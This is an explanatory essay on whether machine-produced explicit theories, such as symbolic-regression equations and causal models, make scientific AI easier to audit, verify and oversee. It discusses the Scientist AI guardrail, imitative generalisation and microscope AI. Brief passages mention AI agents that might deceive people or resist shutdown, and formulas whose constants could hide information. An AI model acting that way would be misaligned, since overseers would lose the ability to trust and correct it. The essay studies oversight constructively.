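# Does Explicit Theory Output Make a Scientific AI Easier to Trust and Oversee?

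## What is an explicit theory, and what would trusting it mean?

Scientific AI is software that helps produce scientific findings, for example by forecasting weather, predicting the shapes of proteins or looking for laws in measurements. Much of it delivers only predictions, but some delivers an explicit theory, which is a finding that people can read and test without the system that produced it, such as an equation or a causal model (a map of which factors influence which). *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to BACON, a program that Patrick Langley wrote in the 1970s. Given the planets' distances D and orbital periods P, BACON built the terms D/P, D²/P and finally D³/P². The last term was nearly the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. Kramer and colleagues add that a model researchers cannot communicate to one another hardly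 qualifies as scientific.

Supporters of explicit theories now also recommend them for safety, arguing that people can audit a theory, verify it independently, and extrapolate from it with less risk. Critics answer that the process behind the theory stays hidden, that the choice of which theories to show can mislead, and that machines produce theories faster than people can check them. Judging these arguments requires knowing what a machine-made theory looks like, how a machine arrives at one, and what a person who trusts it is trusting.

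### One dataset, two models

In *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation*, Ferretti, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked how the state of the lower atmosphere relates to rainfall in the summer monsoon. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The data covered 21 summers at 651 grid points in three-hour steps, about ten million samples. Each sample pairs a rainfall total with the humidity and two measures of the air's heat energy at eleven heights, plus three facts about the surface below. They set aside the last three summers for the final test.

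One of their models was a neural network with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, which accounted for about 58% of the variance in rainfall on the test summers. Anyone with the file can print all 53,000 numbers, but the print-out would be of little use. Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a trained network is fully transparent as mathematics, since every weight can be inspected. But people generally cannot interpret the weights as statements about the thing modelled. A model or process is opaque in this sense when people cannot follow its steps even though they can see all its numbers.

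Ferretti and colleagues also derived formulas. The one that uses only the state of the atmosphere reads:

P = max(0, exp(λ · max(M, I)³) − 1)

Here P is the rain in millimetres over three hours, M measures how moist the lower atmosphere is, I measures how readily air near the surface will rise, and λ is a constant fitted to the data. A reader can see from the formula that rain depends on whichever of M and I is larger, whereas an older, widely used index adds moisture and instability. A reader can also test the formula by changing it. Ferretti and colleagues tried two versions that add M and I, and the share of variance explained fell from 32% to 27% in one and 31% in the other. Their best equation, which includes surface conditions, explained 42%.

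Neural networks helped produce the formulas. A second network, with about 45,000 parameters, first learned how much weight to give each height, which reduced every vertical profile to a single number. The search for formulas then used those few numbers. The weights follow a bell curve with a centre and a width, so they can be written out too.

### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a formula the user has picked, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula (Desmond, 2025, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*). A plus sign can't be changed gradually into a cosine, so the gradual adjustment that trains a neural network does not work on the form. Most programs instead make new formulas by altering and combining the better ones they have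 already tried. Ferretti and colleagues used PySR, a popular open-source program described in Cranmer (2023), *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*.

PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for a·t·t has a multiplication at the top. One of its branches ends in the constant a, and the other leads to a second multiplication, whose branches both end in t. By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting its nodes, so this formula has a complexity of five. Users can change the measure, and Cranmer thinks they should if some function is common in their field. The tree makes a formula easy to alter, because swapping a node or adding a branch still produces a formula.

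The search begins with many separate populations of small random formulas. In each population, PySR draws a dozen at random, compares how well they fit the data, and usually selects the best. It then copies that formula and makes one random change to the copy. It may adjust a constant, replace addition with multiplication, insert a node, or replace a whole branch with a single variable. Occasionally it swaps a branch between two selected formulas instead. Each new formula replaces the oldest in its population rather than the worst, which keeps the population from settling too early on a single form.

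After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and runs a standard optimiser on their constants, so that a promising form does not lose only because its constants were poorly chosen. It simplifies sparingly because a useless expression can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one variable gives x·x − x·y. The populations then exchange some of their good formulas and the cycle repeats.

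Throughout the search, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. This list is the Pareto front, the set of formulas that no other candidate beats on accuracy without being more complex. So the search ends with a list, and a person or a rule has to choose from it.

To illustrate the choice, suppose someone drops a stone from a tower and records that it has fallen 5, 19, 45 and 78 metres after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. They then fit the constants in three candidate formulas for the distance. Each formula's error is the average squared difference between the predicted and measured distances.

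| Formula | Complexity (nodes) | Error | Fall in log error per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3·t | 3 | 122.9 | – |
| 4.90·t·t | 5 | 0.335 | 2.95 |
| t·(4.87·t + 0.10) | 7 | 0.331 | 0.006 |

All three formulas belong on the front because each increase in complexity improves accuracy. *Symbolic regression for precision LHC physics* (2024) lists PySR's three rules for choosing among formulas on the front. "Accuracy" selects the formula with the lowest error, here the seven-node one. "Score" selects the formula with the steepest fall in log error per added node, which is 4.90·t·t. "Best" selects the formula with the highest score among those whose error is at most one and a half times the lowest. This limit excludes the straight line, and the rule again selects 4.90·t·t, the textbook law of falling bodies.

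If the search can use up to thirteen nodes, it can find a cubic that passes through all four points exactly, just as some polynomial of degree N − 1 will fit any N points. The cubic's error is zero, and one and a half times zero is still zero, so the "best" rule now rejects every other formula. The cubic puts the stone at 143 metres after ten seconds, while the five-node formula puts it at 490. Four measurements are very few, and more data would quickly show that the cubic is wrong.

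Desmond objects more generally that such rules have no rigorous justification, and that a different way of counting complexity can change which formulas are on the front. Desmond's alternative is to prefer the formula with the shortest description length, which is the information needed to state the formula plus the information needed to state the data's deviations from it. If the stone's measurements are accurate to about half a metre, the cubic takes over twelve more units of information to write down than the five-node formula, even before counting its extra constants, and it saves fewer than three units on the deviations.

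In practice, people often choose a formula by judgment. Ferretti and colleagues weighed predictive skill, physical interpretability and whether the same structure appeared in three searches with different random starts. They then refitted the constants on a larger share of the data. Agreement between searches matters because a program that tries many formulas can find a good fit by luck.

### Three things to trust

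A forecaster who claims to trust the monsoon equation could mean quite different things. One is that rain over South Asia depends on the larger of moisture and instability, in the way the formula describes. How accurate that theory is doesn't depend on what produced it, and people can test it without running PySR, but they need to know what it covers. ERA5's rainfall figures come from a weather model with known biases in the region, so Ferretti and colleagues present their equations as descriptions of rain as ERA5 represents it, which may differ from what rain gauges measure.

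The forecaster may instead trust the process, which includes the network that weighted the heights, the search, and the researchers who picked from the list. Trusting a process means expecting its next formula to be good too, and one good formula is weak evidence for that. The parts of a process can deserve different amounts of trust. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) different jobs in different trials. It wrote the formulas in some, decided which ones to keep in others, and in others only chose which variables and operators PySR would try. Across 74 physics equations and seven harder problems, the last arrangement, in which fixed numerical tests decided which formulas survived, gave the best overall balance of accuracy, simplicity, stability and cost.

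A larger system may also use the theory, such as a climate model that contains the equation. That system can fail even if the equation is sound, because the code feeds in the wrong humidity or because someone applies the equation to conditions it wasn't fitted to, like January or the Amazon. It can also work well with a rough equation if its builders know the equation's limits. More ambitious designs raise the same issue, including Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, in which a neural network would turn theories into probabilities for answers.

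### Trust, confidence and oversight

Whichever of these a person trusts, the trust is useful only to the extent that it depends on reliability. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust "warranted" when trustworthiness causes it, so if the model became more or less trustworthy, warranted trust would change too. Even a good model can therefore receive unwarranted trust. For example, a reader who believes the monsoon equation because it looks like physics would also have believed a wrong equation in the same notation, so their trust is unwarranted even if the equation is right.

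*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses Lee and See's older term "calibrated trust" to mean confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. Overtrust is more confidence than the system warrants. Undertrust, the blanket rejection of a system that works, is also a failure of calibration.

Oversight depends on what people can do, not only on what they believe. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its outputs, its processes or the way people use it create risks. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their definition has to cover settings such as hospitals and self-driving cars, but for a scientific AI, oversight essentially means that people can find out whether the system's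 output is right and can correct or reject it in time.

Oversight requires the power to correct errors as well as the means to find them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions. An overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk, know that the risk is imminent and which action would help, be able to carry it out, and want to. A readable equation mainly affects what the overseer knows. A forecaster who can see that a formula is wrong but has no authority to remove it from the climate model is not overseeing the model.

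### How a theory was found, and how it is justified

Philosophers of science have long separated the "context of discovery" (how someone came by an idea) from the "context of justification" (what supports it). The terms are usually associated with Hans Reichenbach, who used them in 1938. Karl Popper held that how a new idea occurs to a person may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, repeats the standard example of the chemist Kekulé, who claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream. The finding was scientific because of the evidence that came afterwards.

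Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between discovering a theory and justifying it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains. Most do not take the distinction to mean that a theory is completed first and assessed only afterwards. Symbolic regression is hard to place because a formula's fit to the data is both the reason the search kept it and the first evidence for it.

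Scientists have sometimes felt they had to justify a finding with a more respectable method than the one that produced it. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes how Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo gave measurements of living cells to their own unpublished symbolic regression program in 2017. Within minutes it returned a short equation for when a cell divides. The equation relied on the cell's size multiplied by how hard its neighbours squeeze it, and it predicted division ten times more accurately than any single characteristic could. Guimerà was sure that no reviewer would accept an answer from an algorithm. So the team tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, intending to reach the same answer. They did, and published that analysis in 2018.

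Language models now also produce explicit theories, and so do AI agents, which are programs that use language models to write code and run tests on their own. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) reconstructs one such case from March 2026, about how strongly waves on deep water scatter off one another. The researchers' program could compute the exact strength for any permitted set of frequencies, but they had no general formula, because different polynomials apply in different frequency ranges. One of them typed in a guess that held in a single range, asked the agent to generalise it, and then asked it to repair the case that failed. Those three prompts, over about an hour, led to one formula for all ranges and any number of waves.

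The surviving record contains the prompts but not the agent's replies, so nobody can retrace how the agent reached the formula. Anyone with the program can still compare the formula with the exact values. Zhou and colleagues later gave the same problem to single agents in 18 new runs. Fifteen runs found a correct formula for at least one range, but only four found the complete formula. A person could therefore have good reason to trust the formula but little reason to trust the next run.

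## Why might explicit theories make a scientific AI safer?

Supporters of explicit theories hope that people can check a machine's findings without retracing its steps, as with the wave formula, even when the stakes are higher and the machine knows much more than its supervisors. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains that supervisors who lack the machine's knowledge may approve a plan that looks good to them but has serious consequences the machine could foresee. An explicit theory would give them some of that knowledge. The argument that this makes the machine safer rests on three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

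The audit claim is that people can inspect a readable theory before anyone acts on it, and reject it if it relies on something it shouldn't. If a formula for monsoon rain contained the calendar year, a reader would see it at once and ask why. A network could learn the same dependence, but nobody would find it by reading 53,000 weights. The claim holds only if the theory states everything its predictions depend on, in terms the reader knows, and the reader can recognise a mistake.

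The verification claim is that people can test a theory without trusting whoever or whatever produced it. They can also test an opaque model's predictions by waiting to see whether they come true, but testing a prediction that a new reactor won't explode this way means risking an explosion. A theory that implies the reactor is safe also implies many other things, some of which people can test cheaply in a laboratory. If the theory fails those tests, they can reject it without building the reactor. This works even if the producer is dishonest, provided that the same theory yields both the laboratory predictions and the reactor prediction, and that the testers have their own data.

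The extrapolation claim is that a theory of how something works will stay accurate outside the conditions in the data, where a model that has only learned correlations may fail. An explicit theory is not enough for this. The cubic and the five-node formula for the falling stone were both explicit, yet after ten seconds their predictions of its position differed by 347 metres. The claim therefore also depends on preferring short theories and on the mechanism staying the same in the new conditions. Air resistance, for example, would eventually make the five-node formula inaccurate too.

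### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious proposal that draws on these claims in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that AI agents, which act in the world to achieve goals, might deceive people or resist shutdown if those goals are badly specified. Their alternative, the Scientist AI, explains and predicts but pursues no goals. People could use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

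The design has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories to explain a body of observations. Each theory is a causal model in which statements, written in ordinary or formal language, are linked to the statements that directly cause them. Some statements concern things nobody has observed. For example, if a document contains a claim, the observation is only that someone wrote it. Possible causes of that observation include whether the claim is true and what the author intended.

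Each theory gets a weight proportional to its likelihood, meaning how probable it makes the observed data, multiplied by its prior, which halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and has to make the data 1,024 times more probable than the rival does to equal the rival's weight. Desmond's description length makes the same trade-off between fit and brevity to pick one formula, while the Scientist AI is supposed to keep every plausible theory in proportion to its weight.

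The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories by weight. There are too many theories to list and add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues use Go to explain why they separate the inference machine from the world model. The nine rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Similarly, the laws of physics are short, but working out how a particular molecule behaves may take an enormous computation. The world model can also generate as many practice cases for the network as the computers can handle. Real data is then needed only to identify the right theories, which should take much less of it than learning every answer directly.

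Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable partly because the prior favours brevity. This encourages the concise causal mechanisms that scientists write down, and it encourages splitting a large theory into many small mechanisms with a few variables each, which a reader can take one at a time. They also point to existing science, whose theories people can read even though they explain a great deal of data. Where scientists have no theory and can only fit a large network to the measurements, the world model could in principle output the network's parameters as its theory. But this would be so long that the prior would favour any compact theory that fit the data equally well.

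That last argument assumes that a compact theory exists and that the search finds it. Otherwise, the search will select an opaque theory. A short theory can also be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Readability depends heavily on the language in which the system writes its theories, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

Their design also complicates the extrapolation claim. Because computing power is limited, the system will tend to favor theories that require less computation. For large molecules, it would use the approximations of chemistry rather than the more general equations of quantum physics. Bengio and colleagues accept that such approximate theories may hold only within particular domains, so a reader would need to know where each one applies.

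The 2025 paper's largest concession is that the inference machine's answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", even when the theories behind them are simple. It compares the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition where a splash will land. Users could ask for a justification and question any part of it in more detail, but the justification might not match the computation that produced the answer. So the claim that the system can be audited covers the theories but not the probabilities, which are what most users would see and what a guardrail would act on. LawZero, the organisation now developing the Scientist AI, describes its predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", which goes further than the 2025 paper. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its newer safety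 argument mainly on how training works rather than on anyone reading the theories.

How much each claim matters depends on how the AI is used. If it is a research tool, all three matter, since scientists would read its theories, test them and apply them to new cases. If it is a guardrail, it has to judge an action before it happens, which leaves little time for other laboratories to test anything. Extrapolation matters most for this use, because the most dangerous actions are likely to be ones nobody has tried.

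### Why average over theories?

Suppose doctors have given a drug at doses of up to 100 milligrams a day and are considering 200. Two theories fit the records equally well. In one, the body removes a fixed fraction of the drug every hour, so doubling the dose doubles the level in the blood. In the other, an enzyme removes the drug, and the level climbs steeply once the enzyme reaches its full capacity. The theories' predictions barely differ at low doses, but at 200 milligrams the fixed-fraction theory gives a 1% chance of serious poisoning and the saturation theory gives 90%.

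A system that keeps only one theory has no good reason to choose either, and if it happens to choose the first, it will report a risk of 1%. A system that gives both equal weight will report 45.5%. If the guardrail blocks anything above 5%, averaging will stop the trial, but picking one theory may let it go ahead. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training allows the mistake of relying on one theory, because a network that puts all its probability on one good explanation scores as well as a network that spreads it over several.

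Averaging helps less when the dangerous theory has little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates works like a vote, which can underestimate the danger if the member who is right is in the minority. Acting on the committee's highest estimate of harm avoids this. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the paper proposes multiplying each theory's weight by the harm it predicts, then using the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product.

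The table applies both rules to the drug, on the assumption that the saturation theory takes more bits to write down.

| Extra bits in the saturation theory | Its weight | Average risk | Risk under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 3.7% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1% |

With five extra bits, the average falls below the 5% limit and the trial goes ahead, while the cautious rule still blocks it. With ten, both rules allow a dose that would poison nine patients in ten if the saturation theory were true. Bengio and colleagues prove that, in the simplest setting they study, the cautious estimate will be at least as high as the true risk once there is enough data. But the proof requires the theories to make different predictions about the data people are collecting. These two theories make nearly the same predictions at low doses,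 so telling them apart would take a great many more low-dose patients.

The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list. The 2024 paper gives the example of a fair coin. If the only theories with any weight are that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount, the evidence supports first one and then the other, and never settles. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a search could miss good theories, and compares it to someone with poor sight trying to find every mountain in the world using only an altimeter. Giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed would help, but it wouldn't reveal one that nobody has thought of. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, the methods for generating weighted theories had also worked only on short theories in narrow fields.

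Bengio lists further open problems in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The cautious rule may overestimate risk so much that it blocks useful actions, as the 90% in the table's third row might. The system also has to find the cautious theory quickly each time someone proposes an action. Bengio expects a full explanatory theory to be too large for these calculations, so the system may have to work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. This is a problem for the audit claim, because a reader of a partial explanation cannot see everything the prediction depends on.

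Engineers could average over a set of opaque networks in the same way, but readable theories also help people decide what to test next. If the guardrail blocks the higher dose and the doctors can see that the saturation theory is responsible, they can give a few volunteers 120 milligrams and measure whether the level rises faster than the dose. The Scientist AI is meant to suggest such experiments by looking for those whose results would best distinguish between the remaining theories.

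### Imitative generalisation

The Scientist AI measures a theory's prior plausibility by its length. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using people's judgement instead, and called the idea "learning the prior". Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explains a simplified version called "imitative generalisation".

Barnes gives the example of a network trained on labelled photographs of dogs, in which every husky is standing on snow, that must then label a second set where some huskies are on grass. Two rules fit the first set equally well. One labels a dog a husky if it is large, fluffy and looks like a wolf, and the other does so if the bottom half of the picture has many white pixels. Training on these photographs does not particularly favour the first rule, though even a person who had never heard of huskies would find it far more plausible.

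The method searches for a text, z, that tells people how to label the photographs, and gives each candidate a score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how probable a person finds the text. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts the text would assign to the correct label y for photograph x, and the sum covers every labelled photograph. The formula is again fit multiplied by prior plausibility, written in logarithms. The two husky rules do equally well on the sum, so the first term determines which rule scores higher.

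People can't score millions of candidates, so networks learn to imitate their judgements, and the search uses the imitations. People then use the winning text to help them label a sample of the new photographs, and another network learns to imitate those labels and labels the rest. People work out how a rule learned on snow applies on grass, so the networks only have to copy human judgements on the same kinds of cases they trained on.

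The proposal depends on a demanding form of the audit claim, since people must be able to use the text as well as read it. It also depends on the extrapolation claim, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible where the Scientist AI relies on brevity. That seems reasonable for dogs but is less reassuring for an unfamiliar science, where the right theory may seem absurd, as quantum mechanics did to many physicists. Verification by outsiders matters less, because a text's score depends only on the predictions people make with it, however the search found it.

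Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". A text containing everything a capable model knows might take a person too long to read in practice. Searching through long texts is hard for the same reason as searching for the form of an equation. Barnes's biggest worry is that words may be an inefficient way to convey some kinds of knowledge. People are good at recognising dogs and could add pictures to the text, but it is much less clear how anyone would write usable instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

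Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron detects dogs' ears". People could then leave low-level vision to the network and reason about ears, tails and coats. But the notes might be wrong. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would do as well as a real one on the first set of photographs. Barnes hopes that people would catch the error by noticing that the detector responds to snow and takes no input from ears or fur, which would mean auditing the network rather than a text.

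### Microscope AI

A network with notes is close to what Chris Olah has called "microscope AI". Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied what happens inside neural networks. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes the idea, noting that this is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views. Researchers would train a network to predict some body of data, examine what it had learned, and use that knowledge, rather than the network's outputs, to decide what to do. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, which is useful because it translates. The microscope version would be an interface that showed people all the knowledge about languages that Google Translate contains.

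Barnes finds two safety advantages in microscope AI. Nobody has to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect every piece of knowledge before they use it, including for signs that a concept will fail in new conditions. Microscope AI therefore depends more on the audit claim than the other proposals do. The Scientist AI could still return useful probabilities if nobody read its theories, but microscope AI produces nothing if people can't read what the network has learned. Verification is easier, because people can test extracted knowledge like any other hypothesis. Barnes regards imitative generalisation as a shortcut to the same result, because it searches for readable knowledge directly instead of training a network and then trying to extract it. Both approaches depend on a network's knowledge having some form that people can understand.

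Olah is more optimistic about that than many safety researchers. In Hubinger's account, Olah thinks people could eventually translate a network into readable code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. Olah also expects the difficulty to change as networks improve. Very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need. More powerful networks have clearer concepts, and Olah expects them to keep getting clearer until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, the concepts may stay clear but become alien to people, which would weaken the audit claim for the systems where supervisors need it most.

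Olah doubts that microscopes could compete with agents, even with good tools, and has more hope for other uses of the same research, such as checking a system for faults before release. In one scenario Hubinger describes, developers might manage with microscopes for some time because the tools are very good and the largest group of AI developers is far enough ahead of its rivals that it can do without building agents.

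## What can an auditor check in an equation?

How far the audit claim holds depends on which checks a written formula allows, and a small example is enough to try most of them. Suppose a search program fits this formula to hospital records:

y = 3x/(8 − x)

Here x is the rate at which a drip delivers a drug, in milligrams an hour, and y is the level at which the drug settles in the patient's blood, in milligrams per litre. The records cover rates from 0 to 5. At a rate of 5 the formula gives a level of 5, at 7.9 it gives 237, and at 9 it gives −27, which is impossible. A reader can predict this failure without calculating these values, because the denominator is zero when x is 8. That point is a pole, a kind of singularity near which the result grows without limit.

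### Checks on a single formula

The 8 must have the same units as x, because only quantities with the same units can be subtracted, and the 3 must be a blood level to match y. This check is weak here, because a fitted constant can take whatever units balance the equation. But it shows what kind of quantity each constant is, so a reader can ask what it represents. If an enzyme with a limited capacity removes the drug, 8 would be the most it can remove in an hour, and 3 would be the blood level at which it works at half that speed. Doctors could measure both in other ways.

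Limiting cases are values of x for which people already know the answer. With no drip, the formula correctly gives a level of zero. At very low rates it is close to 3x/8, so doubling the drip doubles the level, which is how most drugs behave at low doses. The slope, 24/(8 − x)², also has the right sign. It is always positive, so a faster drip means a higher level.

A conservation law explains the pole. Once the level has settled, the drug must leave the body as fast as it enters. If the enzyme can remove at most 8 milligrams an hour, a faster drip adds drug more quickly than the body can remove it, and the level never settles. So this pole is real, and the formula no longer applies beyond it, where it gives negative values. A reader has to know what the letters stand for to judge this, because if x were the temperature of a field and y its crop, the same pole would almost certainly be an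 artefact of the fitting.

The formula also shows how much depends on each constant. If the 3 is wrong by 1%, every prediction is wrong by 1%. If the 8 is wrong by 1%, the prediction at a rate of 5 changes by about 3%, but the prediction at 7.9 could be anything from 132 to 1,185 instead of 237. Nobody should rely on the formula near the pole without a very precise measurement of that constant. (Constants can also hide information in their digits, which reading alone won't reveal.)

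Climate scientists have made similar checks on a working equation. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues used symbolic regression to find a formula for the share of an area that clouds cover. They say one advantage of such a formula over neural networks is that readers can see immediately whether it respects physical constraints. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025) describes how they later ran it in a climate model. One part of the formula is −1/(w + i + ε), where w and i are scaled amounts of water and ice in the cloud and ε is a constant. Since w and i cannot be negative and ε is positive, the denominator never reaches zero. With no water or ice, this part equals −1/ε. Automatic retuning against observations cut ε by 42%, to 0.615, so the amount subtracted from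 cloud cover when there is no water or ice rose from about 0.94 to 1.63, on a scale where 1 is fully overcast. This change correctly discourages the formula from predicting clouds that contain no water or ice.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) gives a formula that fails several checks at once. PySR derived it from a neural network that researchers had fine-tuned to predict the gravitational force between a planet and a star. It makes the force proportional to

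(sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)

where r is the distance and m₂ the star's mass. The denominator adds a mass to the inverse of a distance. Rescaled data might excuse that, but not the rest. A heavier star would pull less strongly. The planet's mass is missing, which breaks a symmetry, because exchanging the two masses should leave the force unchanged. And the sines would make the force swing up and down with distance, whereas the real force falls steadily with its square.

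### Bounds over a whole range

Interval arithmetic can show that a formula stays within bounds at every input in a range, which checking a few values cannot do. As *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) explains, it replaces each variable with its whole range and works out the lowest and highest result that each operation could give. For example, if x is a rate between 0 and 5, the numerator of 3x/(8 − x) lies between 0 and 15 and the denominator between 3 and 8. The quotient therefore lies between 0/8 and 15/3, or 0 and 5, for every rate in the range. If x can go up to 9, the denominator's range includes zero, so there is no finite bound and a program can flag the formula automatically.

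The same method can prove that the formula rises throughout the range from x = 0 to x = 5. By the quotient rule, the slope is (3(8 − x) + 3x)/(8 − x)². Over this range, interval arithmetic puts the numerator between 9 and 39 and the denominator between 9 and 64, so the slope lies between 0.14 and 4.33 and is always positive.

But the slope's true range is only 0.375 to 2.67. The estimate is too wide because the method treats the two x's in the numerator as if they could have different values. Suppose doctors knew that the slope could not exceed 3. The formula stays within this limit, but a program that required proof would reject it based on this estimate. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces and bounding the slope on each one lowers the highest estimate to 2.83, which is enough to prove that the formula stays within the limit, but takes ten times the computation.

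Some programs apply these bounds during the search. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) found that this produced formulas that obeyed the constraints, but warned that very wide bounds may eliminate good candidates and end the search too early. The alternative is to test the constraint at selected points. According to *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022), interval arithmetic never passes a formula that violates the constraint but often rejects one that satisfies it, while more optimistic methods do the reverse.

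An auditor of a black box can usually run only the optimistic kind of test. Suppose the auditor could enter drip rates into a program and read off levels, but not see the drug formula inside it. Every test from 0 to 5 would give a sensible answer. Tests at 6 and 10 would give 9 and −15, so an auditor who looked beyond the data would find a problem, and with more tests could trace it to 8. But the auditor could miss a narrower fault. Adding 0.0001/(x − 3.33) to the formula changes its value by less than 0.004 at every multiple of 0.1, but creates a second pole at 3.33, inside the range of the data. Fifty-one evenly spaced tests from 0 to 5 would miss it, while a reader of the formula would see the extra term at once. Interval arithmetic also works on a neural network if the auditor has its weights, but the overestimates tend to grow from one layer to the next.

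### Formulas that scientists rejected or repaired

In practice, some formulas do have singularities within the range of the data. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, Cox, Grundler and Li (2026) used simulations of collisions between gold nuclei to search for formulas that infer X from the flow of protons. X compares how readily particles scatter inside nuclear matter and in empty space. Some of the formulas with the lowest error explained noticeably more of the variance, but Cox and colleagues rejected them because they had singularities within the range of the data. They also tried rescaling the data before the search, but some formulas developed singularities when converted back to the original units, so they used the original units from then on.

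The formulas they kept have poles too, but a reader can find them. One gives X as 9.379/(F₁ − 2.247)⁴, where F₁ measures the protons' sideways flow. That pole is harmless because the matching formula for F₁ stays below about 0.8 over the simulated range. A formula for collisions at a higher energy divides by X, whose simulated values ran from roughly 0 to 2. Before using it near X = 0, a reader would need to know how small those values were.

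Other faults are harder to see. *Vibe physics* describes how Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, guided Anthropic's model Claude through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. The central formula in Claude's draft was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula "looked good and was natural", and then took hours to confirm that it was wrong. Claude repaired the formula after one instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles.

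Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to make, such as whether the result stayed the same when an arbitrary scale in the calculation changed, and whether it matched known results in a simpler approximation. Each check exposed more mistakes in the equations or the code. The written formula made the audit possible, but the audit still needed an expert who knew what to test.

### The asthma rule

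Readable models have also exposed errors where there is no exact theory to check against. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the mid-1990s, when researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of risk factors.

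A system that wrote its findings as rules, and was less accurate than the neural networks, learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The data showed this pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used the pattern to decide admissions might have sent them home without that care. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression.

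Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus ten terms for pairs of facts. It was slightly more accurate than the opaque methods they compared it with. It also contained the asthma pattern and two similar patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain apparently lowered the risk.

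The asthma error was recognisable partly because asthma had its own term, so its whole direct effect appeared as a single number with the wrong sign. The doctors also knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they knew enough about hospital practice to explain why the data suggested the opposite. The curves were less helpful where readers lacked such knowledge. For example, the risk jumped at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only suggest reasons, such as retirement or a change in how doctors treat the very old. The asthma case also doesn't establish whether most people would notice a wrong term without help.

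Finding the error did not reveal the correct risk for asthma patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) removes the asthma term from a similar model, which gives these patients average risk, but notes that their real risk may be higher. It is hard to tell from the records how much higher, because so many of them received intensive care. The term is also an error only for some uses of the model. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing treatment should keep it.

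### What the checks miss

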